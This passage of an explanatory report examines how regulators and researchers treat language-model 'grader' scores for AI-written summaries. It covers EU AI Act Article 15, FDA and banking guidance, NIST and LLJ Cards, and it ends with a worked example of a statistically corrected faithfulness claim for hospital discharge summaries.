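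A grader could help after the 500th patient by picking out unusual cases for physicians to read. Physicians should also check a random sample, because the grader's selections don't include the cases it misses.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people for credit and AI in certain medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and their metrics in the instructions that come with the system. The Commission must work with specialist measurement bodies, as appropriate, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

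The article sets no minimum score, names no metric, and doesn't mention graders. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the same law, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The longer text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* urges providers to present their figures "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals guide how the law is interpreted but do not create duties by themselves.

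artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems that generate "content" and so covers language models. But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and many writing tools are not high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, AI that serves only to assist users or save time does not perform a safety function. A discharge summary tool could therefore fall outside Article 15 unless it is a medical device that the Act treats as high-risk, or performs a safety function in one. That would depend largely on the purpose its maker states.

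The same amendment postponed the duty, which had been due to apply in August 2026 to systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, it will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028. The European Union gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the amendment.

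The word "appropriate" has little content without those standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards bodies write a standard, and the Commission checks that it reflects the law and then lists it officially. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply. The page for Part 4 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project on accuracy alone, gives a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the duty was originally due to apply. Part 2, which covers both accuracy and robustness, already exists as a draft.

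A provider could declare a grader's faithfulness score as one of its metrics. Calling that score "accuracy" without explanation would invite the misunderstanding that the recital warns about, because a system can copy a faulty record perfectly. The provider would also have to show that the system's level of accuracy is appropriate for its intended use, which takes evidence about how serious the remaining errors are. Because the system must perform consistently throughout its life, a score from before its release isn't enough. The provider needs fresh labelled samples as the model, the grader and the hospital's records change.

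Article 15 also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The rule covers systems that continue to learn after release, but summaries can create a similar problem without learning. If a doctor signs a summary with a wrong dose, the summary becomes part of the patient's record. The next summary can repeat the dose, and a faithfulness grader will mark it as supported by the record.

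### American guidance on drugs, banking and benchmarks

American agencies have written guidance on similar questions about models in particular fields. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, which the FDA calls the context of use. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. It plans tests to match that risk, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

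For example, a company might use a model to decide which participants in a drug trial can safely go home after a dose. If a doctor also examines every participant, the model has less influence on the decision, so the company needs less evidence for it. Without that check, the company needs much stronger evidence from patients like those in the trial.

The draft defines AI broadly enough to include generative models. It excludes uses that only make work more efficient, such as drafting an application, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. It also doesn't cover hospitals' summary tools. A company that used a language model to extract side effects from trial records could offer a grader's score as part of its evidence, but it would also have to label a sample of those records, report missed side effects separately, and show that the remaining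 errors are tolerable for the decision at hand. A single average would not be enough, because missing a heart attack matters more than missing a headache.

For more than a decade, American bank supervisors worked from guidance that the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued in 2011. It asked banks to validate their models by examining whether the design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its results with what happened. This work called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who were independent enough to get the model changed. Banks also had to validate models they bought from vendors.

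The 2011 text predates today's generative AI and defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. A grader that scores prose summaries of loan files fits that definition well, although a program that writes the summaries fits it awkwardly. A bank that followed the guidance would therefore have had to validate the grader before relying on its score. Agreement between two models from one company would not be an effective challenge. The bank would need its own reviewers to compare a sample of summaries with the loan files and to check important facts, such as a borrower's income, against evidence from outside the file.

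The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI guidance is voluntary, addresses language models directly. In its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that fits, and report the results with their uncertainty. A grader's score fits this framework most easily. But the draft sets no pass mark, so following it would make a score easier to interpret without showing that the system is good enough for a hospital.

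### Reporting standards for graders

Researchers have proposed more detailed reporting rules for the grader itself. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets out 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions cover the setting and the people it affects, the criteria, the trials that led to the final design, the grader's exact configuration, and how its verdicts were tested.

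Several questions would expose problems that a percentage doesn't show. One is which version of the model was used and when, because a vendor can replace the grader without changing the name of the score. Others are how the final score is computed, whether the test set includes hard cases, and which other models and instructions the developers tried. The last question matters because if a developer tries twenty sets of instructions and reports only the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

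Chehbouni and colleagues object to the usual practice of validating a grader only by its correlation with a reference measure, which they regard as just one aspect of validity. Following Messick, they also ask what harm a wrong result could cause. That question would have been useful to Workado's customers, because a false verdict could get a student accused of cheating or a journalist's article rejected.

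The cards include a question about which metrics a developer used to test the grader, but none requires the grader's sensitivity, specificity or a confidence interval. A developer could complete every card and report only an agreement rate, which can be high even when the grader catches no errors. A regulator that adopted the cards should require all three figures.

### Do scores make oversight better or weaker?

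Supporters of automated scores argue that the realistic alternative is often no check at all. A small hospital can't pay clinicians to read thousands of summaries, but it can run a grader on every one overnight. Scores also let a hospital compare vendors and notice when an update makes a system worse. Similarly, a regulator with a small staff can ask every company for the same measurement.

This argument is strong for screening and monitoring, where people use a grader to find the outputs most likely to contain errors. The argument from comparison holds only if the vendors use the same grader, instructions and documents. Under Article 15 as it stands, two companies can declare different metrics for products that do the same job. If one reports a share of claims and the other a share of whole summaries, a buyer can't tell which product is better.

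Critics answer that an easily produced score can replace the work that would have shown its limits. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that language-model judges remove "good friction", the effort of defining a concept carefully and testing whether the measurement captures it. A busy doctor who sees "98% faithful" above a summary may read it less closely. If an error then harms the patient, the vendor can cite the grader, the hospital can cite the vendor, and the doctor can cite the score.

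The enforcement cases partly address the worry about responsibility. Workado had borrowed both its model and its test results, and the FTC still held the company responsible for what it advertised. Texas likewise made Pieces responsible for explaining its metrics. But both cases concern what a seller tells its customers. They don't settle who is liable when a doctor signs a faulty summary, and neither agreement requires a hospital to check what it buys.

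A hospital can reduce the danger of false assurance by deciding in advance which decisions a score may affect. It might use the score to choose which summaries get a second reader, while a named doctor remains responsible for reading every summary before signing it. It could also measure false assurance by showing some doctors the summaries with scores and others the summaries alone, then comparing how many known errors each group finds.

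### What a defensible claim would contain

A claim that could survive an investigation like Workado's would state what property the figure describes, which sources the grader used, which grader and instructions produced it, how people tested the grader, how uncertain the result is, and what use it is meant to support. For the grader in the worked example, which accepted 92% of 10,000 claims, a vendor could write:

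> We estimate that the patient's record supports 89.7% of the claims in our draft discharge summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.9% to 92.5%. We took one claim at random from each of 10,000 summaries written at this hospital in October 2026. Our grader, whose version and instructions we publish, compared each claim with the patient's complete record and accepted 92%. Clinicians who had not seen its verdicts checked 300 of these claims, chosen at random. The grader accepted 265 of the 270 claims that the clinicians found supported and 12 of the 30 that they found unsupported. We used these results to correct the 92% figure. The estimate does not cover errors in the record or facts that a summary leaves out. It supports using the summaries as drafts that a doctor checks against the record before signing.

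The claim is long for an advertisement, but a vendor could put the first sentence in large type and the rest beneath it. Each part lets the hospital check something, whether by running the same grader on its own summaries, having its clinicians label another 300 claims, or asking for a new estimate after an update.

The intended use matters as much as the interval. If each summary made 30 claims and errors were independent, about 96% of these summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. The evidence that supports using them as drafts would therefore also be a good reason to read them before filing.
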